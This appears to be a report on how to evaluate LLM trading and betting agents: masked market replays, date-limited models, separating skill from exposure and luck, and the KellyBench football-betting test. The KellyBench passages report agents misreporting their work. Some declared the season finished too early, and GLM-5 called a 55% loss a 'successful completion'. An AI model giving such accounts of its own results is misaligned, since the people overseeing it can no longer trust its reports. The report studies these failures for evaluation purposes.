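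The KTD-Fin benchmark uses data on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. It replaces stock codes with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers. The model can use tools to look up prices, compare stocks and check its portfolio. When the model looks up a label, the harness translates it into the real code, fetches the data, and hides the code and dates again before returning the results. Other versions hide only the stock codes, only the dates, or neither.

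To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the share and date behind 200 masked samples. The best model included the right share among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random guessing among 300 shares, so the mask leaks a little information. But no model got both the share and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

They tested every version of the mask on one model, Step-3.5-Flash. With real names, it justified purchases by describing companies as a "liquor leader" or a dependable utility. With masked names, it wrote only about price trends, volatility and losses. Its median return hardly differed, at −2.1% with real names and −1.8% with masked names. As in rta-bench-1, names affected the agent's behaviour without clearly improving its results.

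In the main test, ten models traded with everything masked. Their returns ranged from −24.2% for Kimi K2.6 to +85.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and five models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then separated each return into alpha, which comes from picking individual shares, and exposure to the market and to styles such as buying recent winners. Alpha was +0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models, with Kimi the lowest at −77.8. Qwen's gain came entirely from exposure.

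The main drawback of this design is that it leaves out news and company accounts, which would be hard to disguise. It therefore doesn't test how well models use written information, where LLMs should have their greatest advantage over older methods. The benchmark's conventional statistical models, trained on earlier prices, did about as well as the LLMs, and the best of them gained 86.6%.

News can be masked only partly. In its masked runs, rta-bench-1 replaces the names of companies and their best-known people and products in headlines, removes dates, and rescales share prices. But a headline about a new virus closing factories would still point to early 2020. Masking also removes knowledge that a trader may legitimately use, such as what a company sells and who its competitors are.

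### Models trained only on text up to a date

Researchers can also train a model that has never read about the test period. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so that nothing written after a model's cutoff could enter its training data. Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because modern LLMs usually help write the examples and could add later knowledge. The researchers therefore limited each example to words from a document of the right period, plus simple connecting words.

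Yan and colleagues then had the models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When each year's headlines were labelled by a model with a cutoff in the year before, trading on the labels gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model labelled the headlines for all years, the ratio rose to 3.65.

They also measured what the later model added, using a regression of this form:

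next-day return = β₁ × s + β₂ × (s′ − s) + company and date effects + error

Here s is the label from the model with no knowledge of the future, and s′ is the label from the 2024 model. The difference s′ − s is zero when they agree, so β₂ measures how well the 2024 model's disagreements predict returns. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference was associated with a next-day return 26.4 basis points higher, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of this effect may come from later models understanding text better, since they also scored slightly higher on general language tests. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation because each model was trained on about the same amount of text.

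*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) finds a smaller effect, calling look-ahead in news-based forecasts "relatively modest" and dependent on the model and the task. ChronoGPT, one of the paper's model families, showed no significant effect in the tests by Yan and colleagues, but it barely predicted returns in those tests, so a leak had little predictive power to inflate.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compares a date-limited chat model with larger ordinary ones. In one comparison, the date-limited model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and the larger model had 1.76, from which the paper concludes that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. The difference probably comes from both look-ahead and the larger model's greater ability.

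That uncertainty arises because date-limited models are far less capable than ordinary ones, which is their main weakness. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the DatedGPT models score between 23% and 26%, about the same as random guessing. They can label headlines but couldn't research and manage a portfolio. For now, date-limited models are useful for estimating how much look-ahead inflates a result, but they can't replace the models a test maker wants to compare.

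### How often published studies meet these standards

Xu and colleagues checked 18 papers on LLM trading from 2022 to 2026 against six criteria. A paper fully met a criterion if it documented everything it required, whether or not the paper's results were correct.

| What the paper should document | Papers assessed | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available and when trades took place | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
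| What the model may remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the settings, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row follows the review's tables, while its text gives four papers instead of six.

None of the papers reconstructed which companies belonged to a market at the time or explained what happened to those that left it. The paper on the FinCon agent included only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so eligibility depended partly on news coverage during the test period. The CryptoTrade paper justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests used data from 2023. Of the ten papers that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight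 had no continuous test lasting a full year.

Xu and colleagues selected the papers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the problems are across the field. A missing explanation also doesn't prove that a result is wrong. But FinMem's results are open to doubt because its developers chose the agent's attitude to risk by looking at which setting earned the most during the test period, which no trader could have known in advance. That choice may be one reason FinMem's advantage faded in FinSABER.

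## Telling skill from market exposure and luck

Even in a replay that hides the future, an agent's return may come from market exposure or luck instead of skill. To tell these apart, a test maker can compare the return with those of simple alternatives, subtract what the agent's exposures earned, compare its trades with random ones, and repeat the run.

Wang took all of these steps in rta-bench-1, the replay of the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. At each weekly decision, the agent received a summary of market conditions, its current holdings, and data on the 56 companies, including recent returns, common price indicators and up to three headlines per company from the last 72 hours. The agent could hold shares in at most ten companies, could not borrow or sell short, and paid trading costs. Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and three Claude models. Names and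 dates were masked in 48 runs and real in the other 43.

### Comparing returns with the index and simple rules

The table gives each model's average return in the masked runs, with three baselines that traded the same periods.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
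| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Equal amounts in all 56 companies | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

Every model trailed the index fund in 2026, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it in 2020. All six beat it in 2022, but low exposure to a falling market, rather than skill, could explain that. The agents kept an average of only 44% of their money in shares that year. Someone who put 44% into the index fund and left the rest in cash would have lost about 8% without picking any stocks.

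A simple trend-following rule is a useful second baseline because it shows what an agent could have earned by following prices mechanically. The rule buys a share when its recent average price rises above its longer-term average and sells when the recent average falls below. It earned more than every agent in 2020 and 2026, but five of the six models did better in 2022.

The rule's lead is less impressive because Wang ran five rules and this one was the most profitable. In 2026 the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9%, and four of the six models beat all of them. Picking the best rule after seeing the results favors lucky rules, just as picking the best agent that way favors lucky agents. A test maker should therefore name the rule before the test begins.

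### Separating alpha from exposure

The next step is to estimate how much of the return came from exposures. Wang fits this equation to each run's daily returns:

r − c = α + β₁M + β₂S + β₃G + β₄W + e

- r is the portfolio's return that day, and c is the return on cash, here US Treasury bills.
- M is the market factor: the return of the S&P 500 fund minus c.
- S is the size factor: the return of small companies' shares minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
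- G is the growth factor: the return of the Nasdaq 100 index minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
- W is the momentum factor. Wang ranks the 56 shares by their returns from six months to one month earlier, and subtracts the return of the worst third from that of the best third.
- Each β is the portfolio's exposure to a factor. If β₁ is 0.3, the portfolio typically gained 0.3% when the market factor rose by 1% and the other factors stayed the same.
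- e is the unexplained remainder for that day, which averages zero over the run.
- α is alpha, the average daily return that the exposures leave unexplained. Wang converts it to a yearly rate.

An alpha needs a standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically misses the true value by chance. Alpha divided by its standard error is the t-statistic, and a result is usually called significant if its t-statistic is above 2 or below −2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index by eight percentage points in 2020, partly by favouring growth shares. Its alpha was 3.6% a year, but the t-statistic was only 0.4, so its success is not evidence that it could pick shares.

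None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The most extreme t-statistic was −1.79, for a run in which GPT-5.6 Luna had an alpha of −20.2%. The highest alpha was +23.8%, with a t-statistic of 1.2, for a run in which Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, made five trades. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return when its parts are measured by absolute size.

A single run was unlikely to detect modest skill. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an estimated alpha had to be about 14% a year to reach the threshold. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would reach it only about one time in ten.

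The average over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang calculated the interval by treating the 18 combinations of model and period as separate observations. But the models all traded the same three markets, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The equation also assumes that exposures stay constant during a run, so gains and losses from the timing of changes in exposure can end up in alpha. In the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Bad timing may therefore explain part of that year's negative alphas, which averaged −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini.

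### Checking trades against random choices

Alpha can also be misleading here because Wang's list favours companies that have since done well. The shares that agents bought beat the index by 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, with a t-statistic of 2.8, but the shares they sold also beat it, by 0.94%, so the result for purchases alone doesn't show skill.

Comparing an agent's picks with random picks from the same list removes the advantage that the list provides. For each trade, Wang keeps the date and direction but replaces the share with a random one from the same sector, then measures the replacement's performance over the next five trading days. If an agent buys shares in a bank and they beat the index by 1%, while the other banks on the list beat it by 2%, the agent did worse than a random pick would have.

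Wang repeats this 1,000 times for each run and ranks the agent's average result among the random ones. The agents' average rank was the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected without skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Luck alone would put four or five at each end.

Wang also tested whole portfolios by replacing the company in each holding with a random one and keeping the holding's size the same. On average, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sector, and at the 55th when they came from any sector. The agents may have been slightly better than chance at choosing sectors, but they were no better than chance at choosing companies within them.

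These tests use much more data than the final returns alone, since the 91 runs contain 9,101 purchases and sales. Those trades are not independent, because a surprise in the market affects everything an agent did that day, so Wang groups trades by day when calculating standard errors. A purchase counts as good if the share went on to beat the index, and a sale counts as good if it didn't. By this measure, the average trade lost 0.10% over five days, with an interval from −0.30% to +0.09%.

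Wang also concludes that the agents sold too early, because the shares they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. Most of that gap may be due to which companies were on the list. Those companies beat the index by about 1% over 20 days, or about 0.25% per five days, whether agents bought or sold them.

To find out what the agents were trading on, Wang compared their purchases with the information in their prompts. Five models traded regularly, and all of them favoured companies with good news. However, the news score given for each company in the prompt had almost no correlation with its share performance over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004).

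### Taking the headlines away

Agents earned about as much without headlines as with them. Wang also ran a stricter test that paired each company with another company's news. If understanding the headlines helped the agents, the wrong ones should have hurt them. Returns fell by 2.2 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to +1.1, and the agents' trades were no worse than with the correct ones. When the headlines were correct, the agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions.

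Each version used two models and 18 pairs of runs, so a benefit of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. One result suggested that headlines reduced risk. Without them, the agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5. Wrong headlines had no measurable effect on risk, so the agents probably weren't avoiding losses by understanding the news.

The agents' sales are further evidence of this. After bad news about a company they owned, the agents sold its shares 31.4% of the time. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of the time, presumably because they could see the price falling. Selling wouldn't have helped much, since the shares with bad news beat the index by 1.09% over the next 20 trading days, about as much as other shares on the list.

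### How long skill takes to show

The length of the test limits what any of these methods can find. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that a Sharpe ratio can be converted into a t-statistic if one knows how long the test lasted. For a yearly Sharpe ratio, the conversion is approximately

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The measured t-statistic will still be below 2 about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The last column gives the time needed for an 80% chance of reaching 2.

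| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Recording the balance more often doesn't reduce the number of years needed to tell skill from luck. A year has about 252 trading days, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the yearly one by a factor of √252, so the two effects cancel out. The same applies to alpha. If the standard error of alpha is 7.2% after one year, the error falls to 3.6% after four, and an agent with a true alpha of 3% would need about 23 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

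Published tests are much shorter. In *AStockArena* (2026), a trading benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 finished first with a gain of 10.84% and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.79. The paper converts the gain to a yearly rate of 37.21%, which implies a test of about four months. The t-statistic is therefore about 1.79 × √0.33, or 1.0. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio, 2.23, but its t-statistic was only about 1.3.

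Prediction markets can make it easier to tell skill from luck because they provide more independent outcomes, but detecting a small edge still takes many of them. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, calculates that an agent would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions for an 80% chance of showing an edge over the market, for edges of the size in its simulations.

Two of Wang's experiments show how easily a small sample can mislead. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by 7.3 points on average and helped in eight of nine pairs of runs. When Wang tested the same rules on GPT-5.6 Luna with two seeds per period, they lowered returns by 7.5 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +6.2. The rules reliably reduced how much the agent invested, by 28 points in the second study, so their effect on returns depended largely on how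 the market moved.

### When many models enter

Luck becomes a bigger problem as more models take part, because people look at the winner. Among 100 independent entrants without skill, the best will on average finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. Ross's check of Alpha Arena had the same problem with six models. In *AStockArena*, which had 12, the highest t-statistic was 1.3. The best of 12 independent traders without skill would average about 1.6.

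The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 entrants, each needs a result that luck would produce only 0.05% of the time, which means a t-statistic of about 3.5. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) propose expressing such corrections as a "haircut" to the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years. The Bonferroni correction reduces the ratio to about 0.76 if the strategy was the best of ten attempts, and to about 0.45 if it was the best of 100.

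Another method is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed to correct for both the number of trials and unusual patterns of returns. Its formula, in the version that *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies to trading strategies, is

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)]

Here S is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If N independent trials involved no skill, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would average S₀:

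S₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate, (1 + S²/2)/(T − 1). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. The bracketed term is the best entrant's expected distance above the mean, about 2.5 standard deviations when N is 100.

The remaining terms, skewness (g₃) and kurtosis (g₄), describe the shape of the returns. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme days are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both reduce confidence in a good result. This matters for strategies such as betting against long shots, which can have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the first big loss.

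Suppose the best of 100 entrants finishes a year with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 and normally distributed returns. If it had been the only entrant, S₀ would be zero and the formula would give 98%. With 100 entrants, S₀ corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, and the result falls to 29%. The winner would need a ratio of about 4.3 to reach 95%. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* counted 545 trials and had only 139 test days, and its S₀ for one strategy was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year.

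Counting the trials is harder than using the formula. Xu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. Choosing the combination with the best average involves 12 trials, but choosing the best single run involves many more. Abandoned versions and changes made after seeing results also count as trials. Rerunning the chosen version measures its randomness but doesn't remove the bias from selecting it. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple trials in any of the LLM trading studies they assessed.

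Many trials are also near-copies of each other, so counting each one in full makes the correction too strict. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses an estimate of the number of independent trials. White's Reality Check, described in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), avoids the need for this estimate. It repeatedly resamples the results of every strategy the researcher tried and checks how often the best one would do this well by luck. Resampling whole days keeps similar strategies rising and falling together.

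Neither method can account for unreported trials. A company might test several versions of a model in private and enter only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a general ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the higher rank lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden versions.

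### Comparing models on the same days

Two models that trade on the same days experience the same rises and falls in the market, and much of this shared movement cancels out when one subtracts one return from the other. If both have the same volatility σ and the correlation between their returns is ρ, the volatility of the difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose two models trade on the same days, each with a yearly volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their returns then has a yearly volatility of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 28.3 points if they had traded in unrelated years. If one model is truly ten points a year better, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after about three years of trading on the same days, compared with 32 years of trading in unrelated periods.

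The benefit disappears if the correlation is low, for instance because one agent stays in cash. It also shrinks if the agents have different market exposures. If one keeps 90% of its money in shares and the other 30%, the gap between their returns still moves with the market. In that case, the test maker should subtract the part of each return that comes from market exposure and compare what remains.

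Leading models can be too close to rank even when they forecast the same events. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models earned points for forecasting the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Claude came first with 897 points, and GLM last with 813. The paper drew 10,000 new sets of matches at random from the real ones, and Claude finished first in only 54% of them. Its lead of 22 points over GPT had a 95% interval from −49 to +94.

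Repeated runs reduce a different kind of noise, from the model's own randomness. In rta-bench-1, two seeds of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Reruns with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points. The seed fixes only the labels that replace company names in masked runs, and small code changes may have added to the difference.

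An average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. With one run each, two models would have to be about 13 points apart for the gap to reach two standard errors. With three runs per model, the required gap falls to 7.5 points, and with ten it falls to about 4. But all these runs trade the same stretch of history, so they can only show which model did better in that market. The test maker needs more periods to find out whether that model would also do better in other markets.

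### Tests of stronger models

The models in rta-bench-1 were small to mid-size, and none was a frontier model of late 2026. They also answered a single prompt per decision, without tools or long-term memory, so a more capable agent might find alpha that they missed. However, in the masked test of Chinese shares by Zhu and colleagues, which included stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, nine of ten models had a negative alpha.

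In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) tested newer LLMs, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They work for Everesteer, which runs the test platform. Their agents received futures data with the names and dates hidden, and built statistical models to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days. The agents then bet virtual money on these models in four rounds, each covering about a year of data. The payout rewarded accurate predictions that differed from those of the platform's existing models.

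No agent beat the platform's own benchmark model, which returned 28.2% in most of the experiments. With the same prompts, Opus 5.5 averaged 20.2%, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. These figures are payouts under the scoring rule, not trading profits, because the agents bought nothing and paid no costs. Losing to a specialist-built model doesn't show a lack of skill. In separate runs without betting, 98% of the valid sets of predictions correlated positively with the actual results in all four rounds. The agents could therefore find useful patterns in well-prepared data, but the test doesn't show whether anyone could trade on them profitably.

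Some of the differences between models had little to do with how well they predicted. Eight of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and two of the 16 Kimi agents never placed a bet. Of the 9.1-point gap between Opus and Kimi, 3.6 points came from missed rounds, 3.0 from the quality of the predictions and 2.5 from the size of the bets.

Bencsik and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether these gaps could be due to luck. They randomly reassigned the model names among agents that had received the same prompt, and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. For Opus and Kimi, this happened in 0.6% of cases, which would normally count as significant.

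But the paper contains 27 such tests, so Bencsik and colleagues also applied Holm's correction, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by 27, the next smallest with 5% divided by 26, and so on, stopping when a probability exceeds its threshold. Seven of the 14 results that had seemed significant remained so, including the gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol but not the one between Opus and Kimi.

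The experiments had 6 to 16 agents per group, too few for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation between models. That would take 17 agents per model when comparing two models, and 27 per model when comparing every pair among four. In a separate set of runs with four Claude models, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation in accuracy for seven of the ten prompts.

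At a related event in New York, people ran their own agents on the platform. The best of the 49 participants reached 75.6%, below the benchmark's 94.6%. Only two of the agents that Bencsik and colleagues analysed relied mainly on GPT-6 Astra, too few to judge the model.

Some agents also mistook luck for evidence. Before betting, they could test their predictions on a practice year, which happened to run against the patterns in the much longer training history. In two of the experiments, eight agents then reversed their predictions, five of them despite good results in their own tests on the training data. The later rounds followed the longer history, and 24 of the 25 reversed bets lost money.

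## Grading the strategy as well as the profit: a season of football betting

Telling skill from luck by profit alone can take years, but a test maker can also directly grade an agent's code, notes and record of every decision. Grady and colleagues grade both profit and method in KellyBench, their football-betting test. General Reasoning, which AI Engineer's *General Reasoning* describes as a builder of infrastructure for training and evaluating LLM agents, released the test in April 2026.

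### How an agent plays the season

Each agent replays the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football, and tries to grow its starting money, or bankroll, as much as possible. The season's 380 matches are spread over 100 to 150 matchdays (dates with at least one match).

Before the season starts, the agent receives data from earlier seasons, including results, line-ups, player statistics and odds. It can write and run programs but has no internet access. On each matchday it sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The software then settles the bets and supplies the new results, so that the agent can update its forecasts. A full run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or placing a bet.

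After every matchday, the agent receives a reward:

reward = ln(bankroll after the matches / bankroll before)

Over the season, these rewards add up to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. Doubling the bankroll gives a total reward of 0.69, halving it gives -0.69, and losing everything gives negative infinity, so an agent that follows the reward should never risk its whole bankroll.

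In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began the season by betting on Burnley, newly promoted from the second division, who were at home to the reigning champions, Manchester City. A winning £1 bet on Burnley would have returned £8, which implies a 12.5% chance. The statistical model Claude had built put the chance at 40.1%, for an expected profit of 221%. At that estimate, the full Kelly stake was 32% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, about 8%, a common precaution against wrong estimates. It put another 5% on a draw and on fewer than 2.5 goals, and lost all three bets when City won 3–0.

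The 13% loss came from a stake that Claude had calculated correctly from an absurd estimate, which the record shows but the balance does not. Claude then worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win, and rebuilt it to combine a goal-scoring model with the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll fell to 61% of the starting amount but recovered to finish the season down 0.3%.

### Results of 25 runs

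Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 |
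| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude is too small to rank them reliably. Claude's five results imply a standard error of about 11 points on its average, more than three times that gap. Claude led in the first version of the test, which had only three runs per model, and Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet* reported its loss as 11%. GPT-5.4 took the lead after Grady and colleagues added two runs per model.

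Claude and GPT-5.4 are more clearly separated from the weaker models. After a correction for multiple comparisons, five of the ten pairs of models differed significantly, each including Claude or GPT-5.4. But the tests overstate the significance because they treat the same matchday in different runs as separate evidence, when every run bets on the same matches.

The first version covered eight systems, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), whose headline singled out xAI's Grok as especially bad. Two of Grok's three runs got stuck in loops and declared the task complete in mid-season, and the third went bankrupt. Arcee's Trinity never placed a bet in two of its three runs. Grady and colleagues later dropped both models because neither could reliably finish a season. Grok's poor result was therefore partly a failure to operate the software and is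 weak evidence about how well Grok forecasts football.

Grady and colleagues compare forecasts separately from stakes using log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A lower score is better. On the bets they placed, GPT-5.4 and Claude each had a log loss 0.016 higher than the market's. The gap was 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi.

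This gap is the growth rate from the formula with its sign reversed. At fair odds, a bettor who staked the full Kelly amount on forecasts that were worse by 0.016 would lose about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, or 84% over 115 bets, the average number for GPT-5.4. Cautious staking and luck could both help explain why GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9%.

### What a profitable run can hide

All three profitable runs had weaknesses that their final balances don't show. GPT-5.4's best run staked an aggressive 8% per bet, more than doubled its money, and then lost ten bets in a row in March and April. Its profit depended on one successful long shot, on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, which won slightly more than the run's entire profit for the season.

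Claude's best run began with a test on past seasons that showed a return of 9,858%, because a programming error had let the statistical model learn from the matches it was supposed to predict. Claude went ahead with the model, never adapted it during the season and still gained 21.5%, helped by small stakes. In Gemini's best run, the code calculated every stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the current balance, so the stakes didn't grow with the winnings.

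Bad results can be misleading too. GPT-5.4's most elaborate run tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most so far. It lost 32.9%, the worst of the model's five results. Ranking these runs by profit would put Claude's faulty test far above this more careful design.

*Foresight Arena* makes a related objection, that profit mixes forecasting accuracy with timing, position sizing and appetite for risk. KellyBench mixes these deliberately, because managing a bankroll is part of the task. But a loss of 50% could come from bad forecasts, excessive stakes or a mistyped command, and a developer would need to fix each differently.

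### Plans that agents did not carry out

Many agents didn't follow the strategies they had worked out. In 7 of the 25 runs, agents wrote code for Kelly staking that they never used. Kimi wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but never used it to place a bet. As the run grew longer, Kimi became unable to format its commands correctly and sent the same broken one about 50 times. One malformed command accidentally staked 98% of its money on Burnley against Luton.

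GLM-5 diagnosed its own mistakes especially well. In one run it wrote three critiques of its strategy, correctly noting that it overestimated home advantage and assumed a 25% chance of a draw in every match. It had predicted home wins about 40% of the time, but they happened only about 30% of the time. It did not correct these errors in its model. In another run, it described a 55% loss as a "successful completion".

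Three newly promoted clubs tested whether agents could recognise the limits of their data. The training data began in 1993 and contained no Premier League matches for Luton, which had last played in the top division in 1992. In one run, GLM-5 noticed this on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton, but it kept betting on the other two clubs, Burnley and Sheffield United, whose past results were also a poor guide to their new teams. Claude repeatedly recognised that its model was wrong about promoted clubs but followed it anyway, reasoning that it was supposed to use a model-based approach. In 22 of the 25 runs, agents had no general method for dealing with promoted clubs.

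The instructions may partly explain Claude's reasoning. To stop agents from using remembered results, Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them from betting if they didn't. Overruling the model because the estimate looked absurd might have seemed to break this rule. An agent could have added a general rule for promoted clubs instead, but the warning may still have discouraged sensible corrections.

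Some failures had even less to do with football. Agents declared the season finished too early in 8 runs and used the betting tools incorrectly in 13. One Kimi run declared the season over 39 times while losing 82% of its money. These failures matter to anyone who wants an agent to work unsupervised for months. Because of them, a low score may also reflect a model's handling of this harness more than its judgement.

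### Did adapting during the season help?

Agents could adapt by retraining their statistical models on new results or by changing their strategy after it had done badly. Grady and colleagues grouped the runs by how much the agents adapted. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs 49.6% and static runs 70.0%.

The gap is large, but the agents chose whether to adapt, so it may reflect differences between the models that did and those that didn't. Changes of strategy were rare and occurred only in the strongest models, which probably also did better for other reasons. Kimi, the weakest model by return, didn't adapt at all. It is also unclear how many runs were static. According to the paper's text, most runs never updated their statistical models, but its table of failures lists only 7 of 25.

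Comparing runs of the same model reduces this problem but gives mixed results. Gemini's only run with daily retraining gained 33.7%, while its other four lost an average of 91%. But Claude's most profitable run never adapted. A fairer test would randomly assign agents to retrain after every matchday or not at all, and keep everything else the same.

### The experts' rubric

A low return doesn't show whether an agent could have done better with the data it had. Grady and colleagues therefore wrote a marking rubric with help from experts who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds. It has 45 criteria and a maximum of 52 points, and covers how agents build and test their forecasts, size their bets and deal with changing conditions.

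Grady and colleagues published four of the criteria and kept the rest secret so that the benchmark would last longer. An agent gets one point for full Kelly staking and two for staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. It gets one point for tracking each team's strength with a running average or an Elo rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. It gets two for using a state-space model, which treats strength as a hidden quantity that changes over time. It can also get one point if it treats promoted clubs differently and another if it allows for patterns that arose by luck.

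The table includes results from a person who had two years' experience building football models and a week for the task, and from three additional Claude runs in which the agent saw the rubric before it started.

| | Rubric score | Average return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 73.1% | +5.1% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shown the rubric | 55.0% | −0.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | −11.2% | 5 |
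| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | −7.9% | 5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | −51.6% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | −89.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | −66.0% | 5 |

Runs with higher rubric scores tended to earn higher returns, and Grady and colleagues call the relationship moderate and statistically significant. The link with bankruptcy is clearer. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that some of this link is built in, because the rubric rewards cautious staking, which prevents bankruptcy. A more capable model might also score higher and lose less even if most of the criteria had no effect on returns.

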